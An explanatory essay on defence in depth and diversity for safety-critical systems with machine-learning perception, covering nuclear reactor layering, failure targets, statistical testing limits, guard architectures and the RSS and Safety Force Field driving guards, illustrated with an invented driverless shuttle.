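# Defence in depth and diversity for safety-critical systems that rely on machine-learning perception

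## What guards, redundancy and diversity mean for systems that perceive by machine learning

Defence in depth means protecting a hazardous system with successive layers, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. Diversity means making components that share a job different from one another, so that a single cause is less likely to defeat them all. Nuclear engineers have long used both. The same ideas now matter for self-driving cars, driverless trains, aircraft and robots because these machines increasingly depend on learned perception, which is software trained on data to turn sensor signals into a description of the surroundings. No accepted method can show that such software is reliable enough for the most serious hazards, so engineers add guards. A guard is a simpler component that checks the full-function system (the primary system) while it runs and can override it.

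### The world model

A hypothetical automated shuttle, a small driverless bus, shares its route with cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Its perception component processes signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to build a world model, a current description of the objects and conditions around the shuttle. Its action component uses that model to plan, then controls the motor, brakes and steering. The action component has no other information about the street, so if perception leaves a pedestrian out of the world model, the shuttle will drive straight on even if its planner is flawless.

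In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby derive this structure from the general principle that anything that interacts effectively with part of the world must have a model of that part. They divide the model in two. The local model records what is there now, such as the road layout, the other vehicles, and the pedestrians and their likely intentions. The domain model describes how those things behave, including braking, tyre friction and human reaction time, and is used to predict the local model a few seconds ahead. Engineers can write the domain model down as physics, but the local model is harder to build. A conventional controller can read its state more or less directly from its sensors, as a boiler controller reads a pressure, whereas no instrument on the shuttle can directly detect that a child eight metres ahead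 is about to step off the kerb. Software has to use machine learning to infer that from pixels and laser returns.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers of dependable systems give three everyday words narrow meanings. A failure occurs when a system departs from its specified or reasonably expected behaviour. An error is an incorrect value or configuration inside the system. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a broken part or a design mistake. Suppose the shuttle's training images contained almost no people in wheelchairs. That gap is a fault. It leads to an error when the shuttle's world model omits a wheelchair user, and the error leads to a failure when the shuttle does not brake for her. An error does not always lead to a failure, since the wheelchair user may stay on the pavement or a second component may detect her.

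Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure also depends on which system is being described. A failure of the perception component is a fault in the shuttle as a whole. Some accidents involve no faulty component, only working components that interact in a way nobody foresaw. Bloomfield and Rushby set these accidents aside for perception because, they argue, current learned components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure by themselves.

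Three classic strategies interrupt the sequence from fault to error to failure at different points. Fault avoidance is aimed at keeping faults out through rigorous development. Some faults will still get in, so fault tolerance is meant to detect and correct the resulting errors before they become failures. When the system does fail, failure management steers it towards a safe failure, as when a defective train stops and the operator takes it out of service. Bloomfield and Rushby add resilience, which is recovery after an unsafe failure, such as revising a signalling system after a crash.

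Traditional critical systems rely mainly on fault avoidance and use fault tolerance mostly against hardware breakdowns. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that systems using machine learning must instead rely mainly on fault tolerance. Failure management helps with new technologies where people will accept some learning by doing, but not where even the first failure is intolerable. To recognise an error, however, fault tolerance needs a well-defined requirement to compare the system's state with, and such requirements are hard to obtain for perception.

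### Why learned perception resists conventional assurance

Assurance means justifying a claim that some harmful behaviour will happen no more often than a stated, very low rate. Engineers set out the justification in an assurance case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Testing alone cannot justify such a claim for the worst hazards, because the system would have to run without failure for far longer than anyone can arrange. The rest of the confidence has to come from understanding how the system works.

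For a conventional component, such as the software that controls the shuttle's brakes, this is laborious but possible. Engineers start from a requirement about the outside world (the shuttle stops within so many metres) and write a specification of what the software must do. They then verify that the specification achieves the requirement, that the code implements the specification, and that any code that serves neither, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no harm. A reviewer can ask why any line of code is there and get an answer.

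The same three checks cannot be carried out on a learned pedestrian detector. The first has no adequate specification to examine. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentions in passing that neural networks of the relevant size "lack formal specifications". Defining a pedestrian as a person on foot, for example, leaves it unclear whether the term covers a person in a wheelchair, a child on a scooter or a worker half out of a manhole. The shuttle should stop for all of them but need not stop for a life-size figure on a poster. Even a perfect definition in words would not specify which arrangements of pixels satisfy it, and the training images show that only by example. The second check has nothing to compare the network with, and no engineer can give the reason for any one of its millions of numerical weights, because an automatic fitting procedure set them.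 The third check requires someone who can tell the needed parts from the rest. Developers can only hope that a network that works on the training examples will also work on similar cases, and nobody has a strong method for guaranteeing that, or even for saying what "similar" covers.

This matters more because learned perception can change its output abruptly after a small change in its input, a weakness that researchers call lack of robustness. The best-known demonstrations are adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but the classifier's answer changes completely. Small stickers on a real traffic sign can have the same effect. Some techniques guarantee robustness, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby they have so far scaled only to relatively simple systems, much simpler than a self-driving car's object detector. They also point out that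 robustness is not the property a safety engineer is after. For example, a network that labels every wheelchair user as street furniture, however the input is perturbed, is robust.

Perception can also fail without an attacker. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran a self-driving golf cart on rollers in a laboratory and put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. The cart used a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector. The picture had a lot of white space around the car, and in many runs the detector labelled the whole panel "bed". It labelled some nearby test equipment "fridge". The team thought the most likely explanation was that the training images had shown cars in other contexts. The detector is old and a printed panel is an unusual target, so the case is weak evidence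 about error rates today. But it shows that white space, which no engineer would have listed as relevant, can determine the output. The team's fully virtual simulator had not revealed the problem.

The fatal collision between an Uber test car and a woman pushing a bicycle, in Arizona in March 2018, combined both difficulties. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount from the accident investigation, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, alternated between the two, and then switched from bicycle to unknown and back to bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a path for her. The car's method of combining its sensors was particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody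 yet knows how to provide assurance for those either.

### Two views of what to do about it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives. From the dependability perspective, a learned component is an untrusted black box. Its developers should train it as well as they can, but the safety argument relies on guards, not on that training. These guards may have simpler guards of their own, down to a backup that engineers build and assure without machine learning. From the trustworthiness perspective, careful training, analysis, testing and restriction can provide assurance of the learned component itself, and the safety argument may rely on that assurance.

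The main argument for the dependability view is that strong assurance requires understanding, so the strong claim has to rest on something that people do understand. Engineers took much the same approach when they had to use off-the-shelf software of unknown pedigree in critical systems, which they could not look inside either.

The argument for the trustworthiness view starts with what a guard needs. Conventional software can feasibly simulate the shuttle's next manoeuvre against the world model and veto it if it ends in a collision. But a guard that uses the primary system's world model inherits its omissions, including the missing pedestrian. A guard that builds its own model with, say, a radar and a fixed braking rule will tend to brake late and hard, sometimes for harmless objects, and will do nothing about hazards other than the ones its designers chose. More sophisticated perception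 could detect danger earlier and allow a gentler response, but at present that generally requires machine learning. Some groups therefore propose adapting the conventional process by writing requirements, identifying hazards, and then collecting training data of sufficient size, coverage and quality to encompass them all. The weak point is the requirement that the data be sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby, who do not regard AI-generated labels as high quality, add that developers often rely on them because there is so much data to label.

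They place actual practice on a spectrum between the two views, according to how much assurance credit the safety argument takes for the learned parts. A drone that only has to stay inside a fixed block of airspace can be placed at the dependability end, since ordinary navigation equipment can check its position, but the shuttle does not fit well there.

In a short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take a harder tone than before. They describe attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy as "intrinsically difficult" and say that these typically yield little credible assurance. They urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI and give up on "Safe AI". Yet they allow a guard to use machine learning, provided that it differs from the primary system, because perception without machine learning is so hard. Their position on perception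 is therefore closer to the middle than their slogan suggests. The description of the trustworthiness view given here is also theirs, although they doubt that view and invite others to write the complementary account.

### Redundancy, diversity and depth in a nuclear plant

The middle of the spectrum calls for several imperfect layers, which the nuclear industry has long experience of arranging. Its practice also shows why redundancy, diversity and defence in depth are different. The examples below come from EDF's *General architecture of the Instrumentation and Control systems* (2012), part of the safety report for the UK EPR reactor design.

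Redundancy means having more than one component able to perform a function, whether or not the components are alike. The EPR's protection system, which shuts the reactor down, has four divisions whose redundant sensors and cables are physically separated. The control rods drop when two of the four divisions signal a shutdown, so a burnt cable in one division can't prevent a shutdown or cause one.

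Running four copies of a system gives little protection against a mistake that all four contain. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* warns that redundant divisions may run common software, and that they will execute its faults simultaneously if their inputs are similar enough. The failure of several components from one shared cause is called a common-cause failure, and the remedy is diversity. EDF backs up the protection system with a safety automation system on another make of computer, which has a different processor, operating system and engineering tools. A second backup is a safety system with no computers in its logic, built from transistors, transformers and other simple parts. The sensors also differ. For frequent faults, the protection system has its own group of sensors, and the two backups share a different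 group.

How much diversity is enough remains a matter of judgement, and the IAEA reports that countries have reached no consensus on it. Separate companies supply the EPR's two computer platforms, but one of the two product groups used to belong to Siemens, the other's parent company.

Defence in depth concerns the order in which systems act. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of nuclear practice, an operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If conditions drift, a limitation system keeps the plant inside a safe envelope while it continues to produce power. If that is not enough, the shutdown system stops the reactor. EDF's claims for the corresponding EPR systems and the two backups show that safety depends on some of them more than on others.

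| System | Job | Platform | Claimed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process automation | Runs the plant in normal conditions | SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10 |
| Reactor control, surveillance and limitation | Controls the core and keeps it within limits | TELEPERM XS | 1 in 100 |
| Protection | Shuts the reactor down | TELEPERM XS | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety automation | Diverse second line, including shutdown | SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 100 |
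| Non-computerised safety | Acts if the computerised systems are lost | UNICORN | 1 in 1,000 |

EDF states these figures per demand or per year, depending on the system. A demand is an occasion on which a safety function must act, and a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand.

The shutdown system carries the main safety claim. The limitation system makes demands on it rarer, which is useful because an emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive. As an invented example, suppose a plant drifts towards its limits ten times a year. With no limitation system, a shutdown system with a pfd of 1 in 10,000 would fail about once in a thousand years. If a limitation system deals with 99 of every 100 drifts, the shutdown system faces one demand every ten years and would fail about once in 100,000 years.

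That second figure is based on the assumption that the shutdown system is no more likely to fail on the drifts that the limitation system missed than on any others. In the EPR, this assumption is open to question because both systems run on TELEPERM XS. EDF acknowledges that one common cause could disable both and leave the control rods up when they should drop. If that happened, EDF would rely on the safety automation system, which runs on the other platform, to bring the reactor under control.

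Bloomfield and Rushby apply the three layers to road vehicles. On the shuttle, the primary system would correspond to plant control. A second system, also with learned perception but simpler and dedicated to safety, would correspond to limitation, and a conventionally engineered emergency brake would correspond to shutdown. Suppose the primary system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake detects only an obstruction, at close range, and stops the shuttle violently. A safety system that had detected a possibly hazardous object earlier could have moved the shuttle into another lane, so that the brake was not needed. Nobody has to prove that the middle layer is highly reliable, because it supports only the claim that the brake will operate rarely enough for passengers and other road users to tolerate it.

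The comparison is weakest at the most important layer. A reactor's shutdown system acts on measured quantities such as temperature and pressure, and dropping the control rods is nearly always safe. The shuttle's emergency brake has to detect obstacles on an open street without learned perception, and a sudden stop in traffic can cause a rear-end collision, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out.

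## Setting a failure target and finding what testing can show

Before engineers can decide how many guards a system needs, or how good each must be, they need to know how often the whole system may fail. Hazard analysis gives them that number. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe how this is usually done for aircraft. Engineers first describe the environment and what the system must do in it. They then look for circumstances in which the system's function and environment could together lead to harm, and write safety requirements that include acceptable failure rates. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They blame the requirements themselves, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

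A tolerable failure rate is of little use until engineers have specified the hazard, the kind of demand that can lead to it, and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system may operate. A vehicle that meets one obstacle an hour on a quiet campus might meet fifty in a market street, and the same perception software would then cause fifty times as many collisions an hour.

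### Targets for aircraft and cars

Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, to be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the whole life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that the failure rate must therefore be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour, because all the aircraft of a modern type together make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes each.

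Proposed targets for cars start from the safety record of human drivers. American roads saw 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, according to government figures in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target roughly ten times better, one death per billion miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which they round to 10⁻⁷. They doubt the public would accept this target, and cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the present toll, would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers is therefore plausible, and would be about as strict as the target for aircraft.

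Even the more modest aim of matching a human driver is hard to define. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, asks which human is the baseline. The national average includes drunk drivers, motorways and icy nights, so it is a lenient standard for a vehicle that drives only slowly and by day. An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. A fleet that halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians would beat the average, yet fail Koopman and Widen's proposed criterion of not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Their other criteria include avoiding driving that would be negligent in a person and conforming to industry safety standards. On this view, a numerical target is necessary, but meeting it is not enough to make a vehicle acceptable.

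### The shuttle's target

The invented shuttle carries passengers around a fixed loop through a town. Its ODD is that loop, in daylight, without snow or fog, at up to 25 kilometres an hour. The hazard is a collision with a person, vehicle or object in its path. A demand is an occasion on which the shuttle will hit something unless it brakes or steers away. A survey of the route found an average of one demand per operating hour. The town will tolerate at most one harmful failure in 10⁷ hours.

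The rate of harmful failures is the number of demands per hour multiplied by the probability of failure on demand (pfd). With one demand an hour, the pfd must be at most 10⁻⁷. This limit applies to the whole system, including the primary system and every guard. On a busier route with ten demands an hour, the required pfd would be 10⁻⁸. For a fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each working 4,000 hours a year, the target allows one such collision about every two and a half years.

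### How much failure-free testing a target needs

Suppose a system has a pfd of p. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−np) for small p. A tester wants n to be large enough that a system with this pfd would get through the test without a failure only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3.0, so the test needs about 3/p demands with no failures.

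The "95% confidence" from such a test means that a system worse than p would have failed at least once in more than 95% of tests that long. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good enough. That probability also depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

For the shuttle, 3/p is 3 × 10⁷ demands. At one demand an hour, a single vehicle running continuously would need about 3,400 years, and a hundred vehicles would need about 34 years. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, even if the engineers attribute the failure to chance and leave the system unchanged.

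Others have reached similar results for cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it matches the average American driver. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Koopman and Wagner applied the factor of three to New York's taxis, which had one critical crash per 134 million miles. Showing that a vehicle matches that rate would take about 400 million miles.

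Aircraft makers do not try to show statistically that their software meets the 10⁻⁹ target. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) explains that Western aviation regulators do not require this and instead accept evidence that the developers followed demanding practices. Britain's nuclear regulator wants evidence of good production and also independent checks, including statistical testing. It can ask for such testing because individual nuclear protection systems usually have far less extreme targets.

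The same is true of a single channel, one complete path from sensing to output. If the shuttle's designers claim only a pfd of 10⁻³ for a channel, they need 3,000 failure-free demands, or about four months for one vehicle. This makes using several channels attractive in practice, but two channels at 10⁻³ together reach 10⁻⁶ only if they fail independently, which the designers have to establish separately.

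### When the test result is valid

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that valid testing is difficult even at 10⁻³. The demands must be a random sample of real use, and driving the shuttle about haphazardly does not provide one. Three thousand demands collected in July provide little evidence of how the system performs in low December sun. The 3/p rule also assumes that demands are independent. A camera may record hundreds of frames while one cyclist crosses the road, but they amount to one demand, so a tester who counted frames would reach 3,000 after far too few demands.

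Testing also requires judging each result correctly, which is difficult when a guard intervenes. If the guard brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts must use earlier recordings to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the answer depends on their simulation. The records must also distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor whose log contains only the number of failures can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even when trying to be cautious.

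The third condition is that neither the system nor its use changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all testing to use the same software version. It says that carrying over results from earlier versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain what the retraining changed. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) called the RAND study dated, partly because each software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate previous experience. Ladkin (2025) replied that the calculation and its conclusion still stand. Both points seem right. The study assumed an unchanging vehicle, and changes make it harder to show by mileage that a vehicle is safe, so the study's mileage figure is, if anything, too low.

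### Conservative Bayesian inference

Unlike the 3/p rule, Bayesian inference uses what engineers know before testing begins. An assessor states a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd, and updates it as results come in. But nobody can honestly specify the whole set, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the parts the assessor made up.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only a fragment of the prior. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) present in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no worse than some ambitious engineering goal ε. The mathematics then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after testing. For a failure-free test of a claim p, the worst case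 puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and all the doubt just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. It follows from their theorem that 95% confidence requires about

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

failure-free demands. If the shuttle's engineering goal is a pfd of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times better than its target, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one shuttle |
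|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million | 5,900 years |
| 50% | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 90% | 7.5 million | 860 years |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing to a quarter of what the 3/p rule requires, and weak confidence increases it. Even with the saving, 860 years of testing is impractical. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars, where 90% prior confidence reduced RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million and 10% raised it to 476 million. The method is more useful for a channel claimed at 10⁻³, where 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻⁵ reduces the required demands from 3,000 to about 750.

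Zhao and colleagues also considered moving the car to another city. Suppose 69 million fatality-free miles have established the claim in city A, and the assessor is 99% sure that the car is no more dangerous in city B. City B still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% sure, city B needs 170 million. The same figures apply to a new software version, so even a small doubt about an update adds millions of miles of testing.

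A small chance that a system is much less reliable than expected can dominate its overall risk. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of someone who is 90% sure that a system's failure probability is 10⁻⁷ but sees a 10% chance that it is 10⁻². The overall failure probability is then about 10⁻³, nearly all of it due to the 10% doubt.

### Bootstrapping and Koopman's objection

If nobody can show before deployment that the system meets its lifetime target, a more modest claim may be enough to begin with. The operator could assess whether a small fleet will get through its first year without a harmful failure, then use that year's experience to justify the next, perhaps with more vehicles. This approach is called bootstrapping. Bishop and colleagues worked out how far each period of safe operation can support the next.

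In their simplest version, the assessor states a prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, so its pfd is zero. The assessor again uses CBI to make the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining cases. To be 95% confident that the system will run without failure for as long as it already has, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 82%. This rises to 92% for a period five times as long and 95% for one a hundred times as long, where the past operation adds almost nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that without any prior information, n hours without failure give only about an even chance of another n.

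Suppose the shuttle's assessors can justify 92%, and ten shuttles have each run for 1,000 hours without a harmful failure. The assessors can then be 95% confident that the fleet's next 50,000 hours will also be free of harmful failures. If each shuttle runs for 4,000 hours a year, those hours will last ten shuttles fifteen months, but fifty shuttles only three months. An operator can therefore limit the risk by limiting the growth of the fleet.

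However, the claim is weaker than the original target. A shuttle that exactly met the target would have a 0.5% chance of a harmful failure in 50,000 hours, while bootstrapping allows a 5% chance. One mishap would also invalidate the argument, because it would prove that the pfd is not zero.

Koopman objects to the whole approach in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), arguing that relying on mishap-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), an outline of the talk, states that testing for safety with no driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix that. He would base decisions to extend operation on the safety case instead of the miles driven.

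Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman's criticism applies to bootstrapping from tests and experience alone, and that he accepts bootstrapping where there is justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the initial risk is tolerable and experience then reduces the estimate. Koopman's talk goes further than the position they attribute to him, because in it he also rejects "probably perfect" arguments, which rest on this kind of prior confidence. In practice, they disagree about whether anyone has justified the starting figure. If the shuttle's 92% is a guess, so is the 95% calculated from it, and passengers and pedestrians are the ones at risk if it is wrong.

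### Why learned perception lacks prior confidence

For conventional software, an assessor can at least ask how many similar systems, built and verified in the same way, later proved free of dangerous faults, but the answer can still be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

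For learned perception, there is much less evidence to support the prior, because engineers cannot carry out the necessary verification on a neural network. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats fault-free self-driving software as an unrealistic expectation. The assessor could settle for confidence that the pfd is small, but the method's pessimism then limits what testing can show. Bishop and colleagues point out that if the best bound the evidence supports is 10⁻³, the prediction stays no better than 10⁻³ even after 10⁹ demands without a failure, unless further simulation or analysis improves the prior.

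Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the prior confidence from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a truck in a mine, where a lidar and a braking rule may cover most of the danger. They would not make the same claim for cars sold to the public, because those cars meet hazards too complex for a simple device to detect or resolve. The shuttle runs a fixed route at low speed, but it shares the street with other road users. The prior confidence its assessors can claim therefore depends on how much of the danger a simple guard can handle.

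## Choosing an arrangement of guards and channels

The source of a guard's information about its surroundings largely determines how much of the danger it can handle. Bloomfield and Rushby classify guarded systems on this basis. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no machine learning to perceive or act, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on machine learning, usually for perception, so the doubts about the primary system's perception also apply to the guard.

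A drone that only has to stay inside a block of airspace fits easily into the assured group. Guarding the shuttle is harder, because the guard needs the obstacles' positions before it can check a manoeuvre.

### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight architectures built from the same few parts: the primary system's perception and action components, and two kinds of guard. An action guard checks each planned action against a world model and can override it. A backup guard uses no machine learning and relies on its own crude reading of the surroundings.

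| No. | What is added | What the guard works from | Assurance | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the primary system runs alone | No guard | Unassured | Any failure of the primary system can cause harm |
| 2 | A backup guard | Its own crude reading | Assured | Late, hard interventions, and only for the hazards it covers |
| 3 | An action guard, but no backup | The primary system's world model | Unassured | Perception errors pass straight through |
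| 4 | An action guard and a backup guard | Action guard: the primary system's world model. Backup: its own reading | Assured, by the backup | Only the backup can catch a perception error |
| 5 | An action guard with its own learned perception | A second, different world model | Unassured | A second perception system to develop, and false alarms when the models differ |
| 6 | A second perception system that helps to build one shared world model, and an action guard | The shared model | Weakly assured | Combining the two can introduce errors, and there is no backup |
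| 7 | Architecture 6 with a backup guard | Action guard: the shared model. Backup: its own reading | Assured, by the backup | Many parts, which must work well together |
| 8 | Architecture 7 with several backup guards and a detector that selects one | As in 7, with each backup specialised for one driving situation (a micro-ODD) | Assured | The detector needs assurance too |

The architecture numbers are not a ranking. A single backup guard is enough to make a system assurable, as in architecture 2, while architecture 5 remains unassured even with an action guard and two perception systems. The extra layers in architectures 4 and 7 are meant to make the backup's rough interventions rarer, like the limitation system in a nuclear plant.

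The labels in the table describe what engineers can guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that an unassured vehicle may still drive well most of the time, and suggest that readers with some confidence in well-examined learned components read "unassured" as "somewhat assured".

Each extra layer also adds work and complexity and gives an attacker more openings, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend weighing against the advantages of diversity. The layers also have to be compatible. For example, the shuttle's planner may find a safe path that passes close enough to a bollard to trigger the emergency brake. The planner then has to take a worse path, or passengers will suffer an unnecessary emergency stop. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby want designers to develop the layers together while preserving the differences on which the safety argument relies. They call these requirements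 challenging, and the two conflict because the easiest way to make layers agree is to make them alike.

### One missed pedestrian

Suppose a man is carrying a mattress across the road as the shuttle approaches at 25 kilometres an hour. The primary system's learned perception does not recognise the man and mattress together as a person or an obstacle, and leaves them out of the world model.

In architecture 3, the planner keeps the shuttle at the same speed. The action guard simulates that plan against the same world model, which shows an empty road, so the guard approves the plan and the shuttle hits the man. The guard has worked as designed, and a mathematical proof of its code would still be valid.

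In architecture 4, the planner and action guard make the same mistake, but the backup guard can still act. Suppose the backup guard is a radar connected to the brakes, which slow the shuttle at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The shuttle then needs about 6 metres to stop. If the radar detects the man at 8 metres, the shuttle stops just short of him and throws its passengers forward. If the radar detects him at only 5 metres, the shuttle hits him at about 13 kilometres an hour.

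Architecture 6 gives the shuttle a second perception system with a different design and different training data. If that system detects the man, and the software that combines the two systems' outputs keeps him in the shared world model, the planner can slow the shuttle early and gently. The action guard can then also veto a plan that would hit him. But if both systems miss him, or the combining software discards the lone detection as an error, no other layer remains to protect him.

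In architecture 7, the second perception system provides the same opportunity to stop gently, and the radar brake is still available if that opportunity is missed.

In a year of 4,000 service hours, the shuttle meets about 4,000 demands. If its primary perception misses one in 1,000, a shuttle with architecture 4 will need about four emergency stops a year for this reason. The action guard cannot reduce that number, because it catches only bad plans. If the second perception system in architecture 7 leads to a correct shared model in nine of every ten of these misses, the shuttle will need an emergency stop for this reason once every two and a half years.

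Neither figure shows that the shuttle meets its target pfd of 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument for architecture 4 can rely on the primary system missing no more than one demand in 1,000, the backup may fail on at most one in 10,000 of the demands that reach it. If the argument cannot rely on the learned parts, the backup must achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁷ on its own. "Assured" in the table therefore applies only if someone can build a backup guard with the required pfd, which the table does not give.

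### Action guards that share the world model

Some of the most carefully worked-out guards for self-driving cars are action guards, the type used in Architecture 3, and their mathematics is sound. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that software can check. Its aim is that the car never causes a crash. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape a driver who swerves into it.

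The simplest rule is not to hit the vehicle in front. The minimum safe following distance is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle, v_f is the speed of the front one, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front vehicle brakes at a_max,brake, while the rear one accelerates at a_max,accel throughout its response time and then brakes at only a_min,brake. The first three terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front vehicle covers. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

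Suppose the shuttle is following a car, and both are travelling at 25 kilometres an hour. The shuttle takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. It then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is gentle enough for standing passengers. The car in front can brake at 8. The minimum distance is therefore 11.2 metres. If the shuttle had to allow for a car that could stop instantly, the car's braking distance would be zero and the minimum would rise to 14.2 metres, the same as for a stationary car. The larger distance would be safer but would hold up traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values.

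They prove that a car following the rule will not hit the one in front. The formula allows for the worst case, so when the gap first becomes too small, the rear car still has just enough room to respond and stop. It must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not start again while the gap is unsafe. The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes too small. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum or reverses.

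It also fails if the front car is missing from the world model. RSS calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each other road user and applies the strictest one. A road user whom perception has missed contributes no limit, so the man with the mattress has no effect on the calculation, however cautious the assumed values are.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing failures as a separate problem from their driving rules. They propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. They claim that about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving would then be enough to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, whereas direct testing would need 10⁹ hours. This reduction is possible only if the subsystems seldom miss the same object, so the safety claim depends on their independence, which the driving rules do not establish.

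*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparable guard from the chip maker NVIDIA. The guard assigns every road user a safety procedure, which for a car is to brake firmly while holding its course. It then calculates each road user's "claimed set", the places the road user could occupy at each moment if it braked at least that firmly, up to its physical limit. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, each road user must do at least as much to prevent the overlap as its safety procedure would. A road user's claimed set never grows while it follows the procedure, so road users who all obey the rule cannot collide. The same rule covers following, crossing and changing lanes, and it allows a swerve when that is better than braking.

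The Safety Force Field allows for imperfect perception more than the RSS distance formula does. It uses the worst case within each measurement's range of uncertainty, such as the nearest position an object might have. NVIDIA also adds margins for delays and imperfections in other components. The guard ignores traffic lights, signs and rights of way, so a misread sign can't disable its protection. It assumes that someone may be hidden around a blind corner or behind a parked van, and slows the vehicle accordingly.

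None of this protects the man with the mattress. He is in plain view on a stretch of road that the world model records as empty, so the guard has no measurement of him to widen and no hidden area to allow for. According to NVIDIA's software documentation, the guard checks safety against the obstacles in a list supplied to it. For missed detections, Nistér and colleagues rely on redundant perception, and suggest calculating the limits separately for three or more perception systems and allowing any action that a majority allows. With three systems, the shuttle would be allowed to drive on if two of them missed the man.

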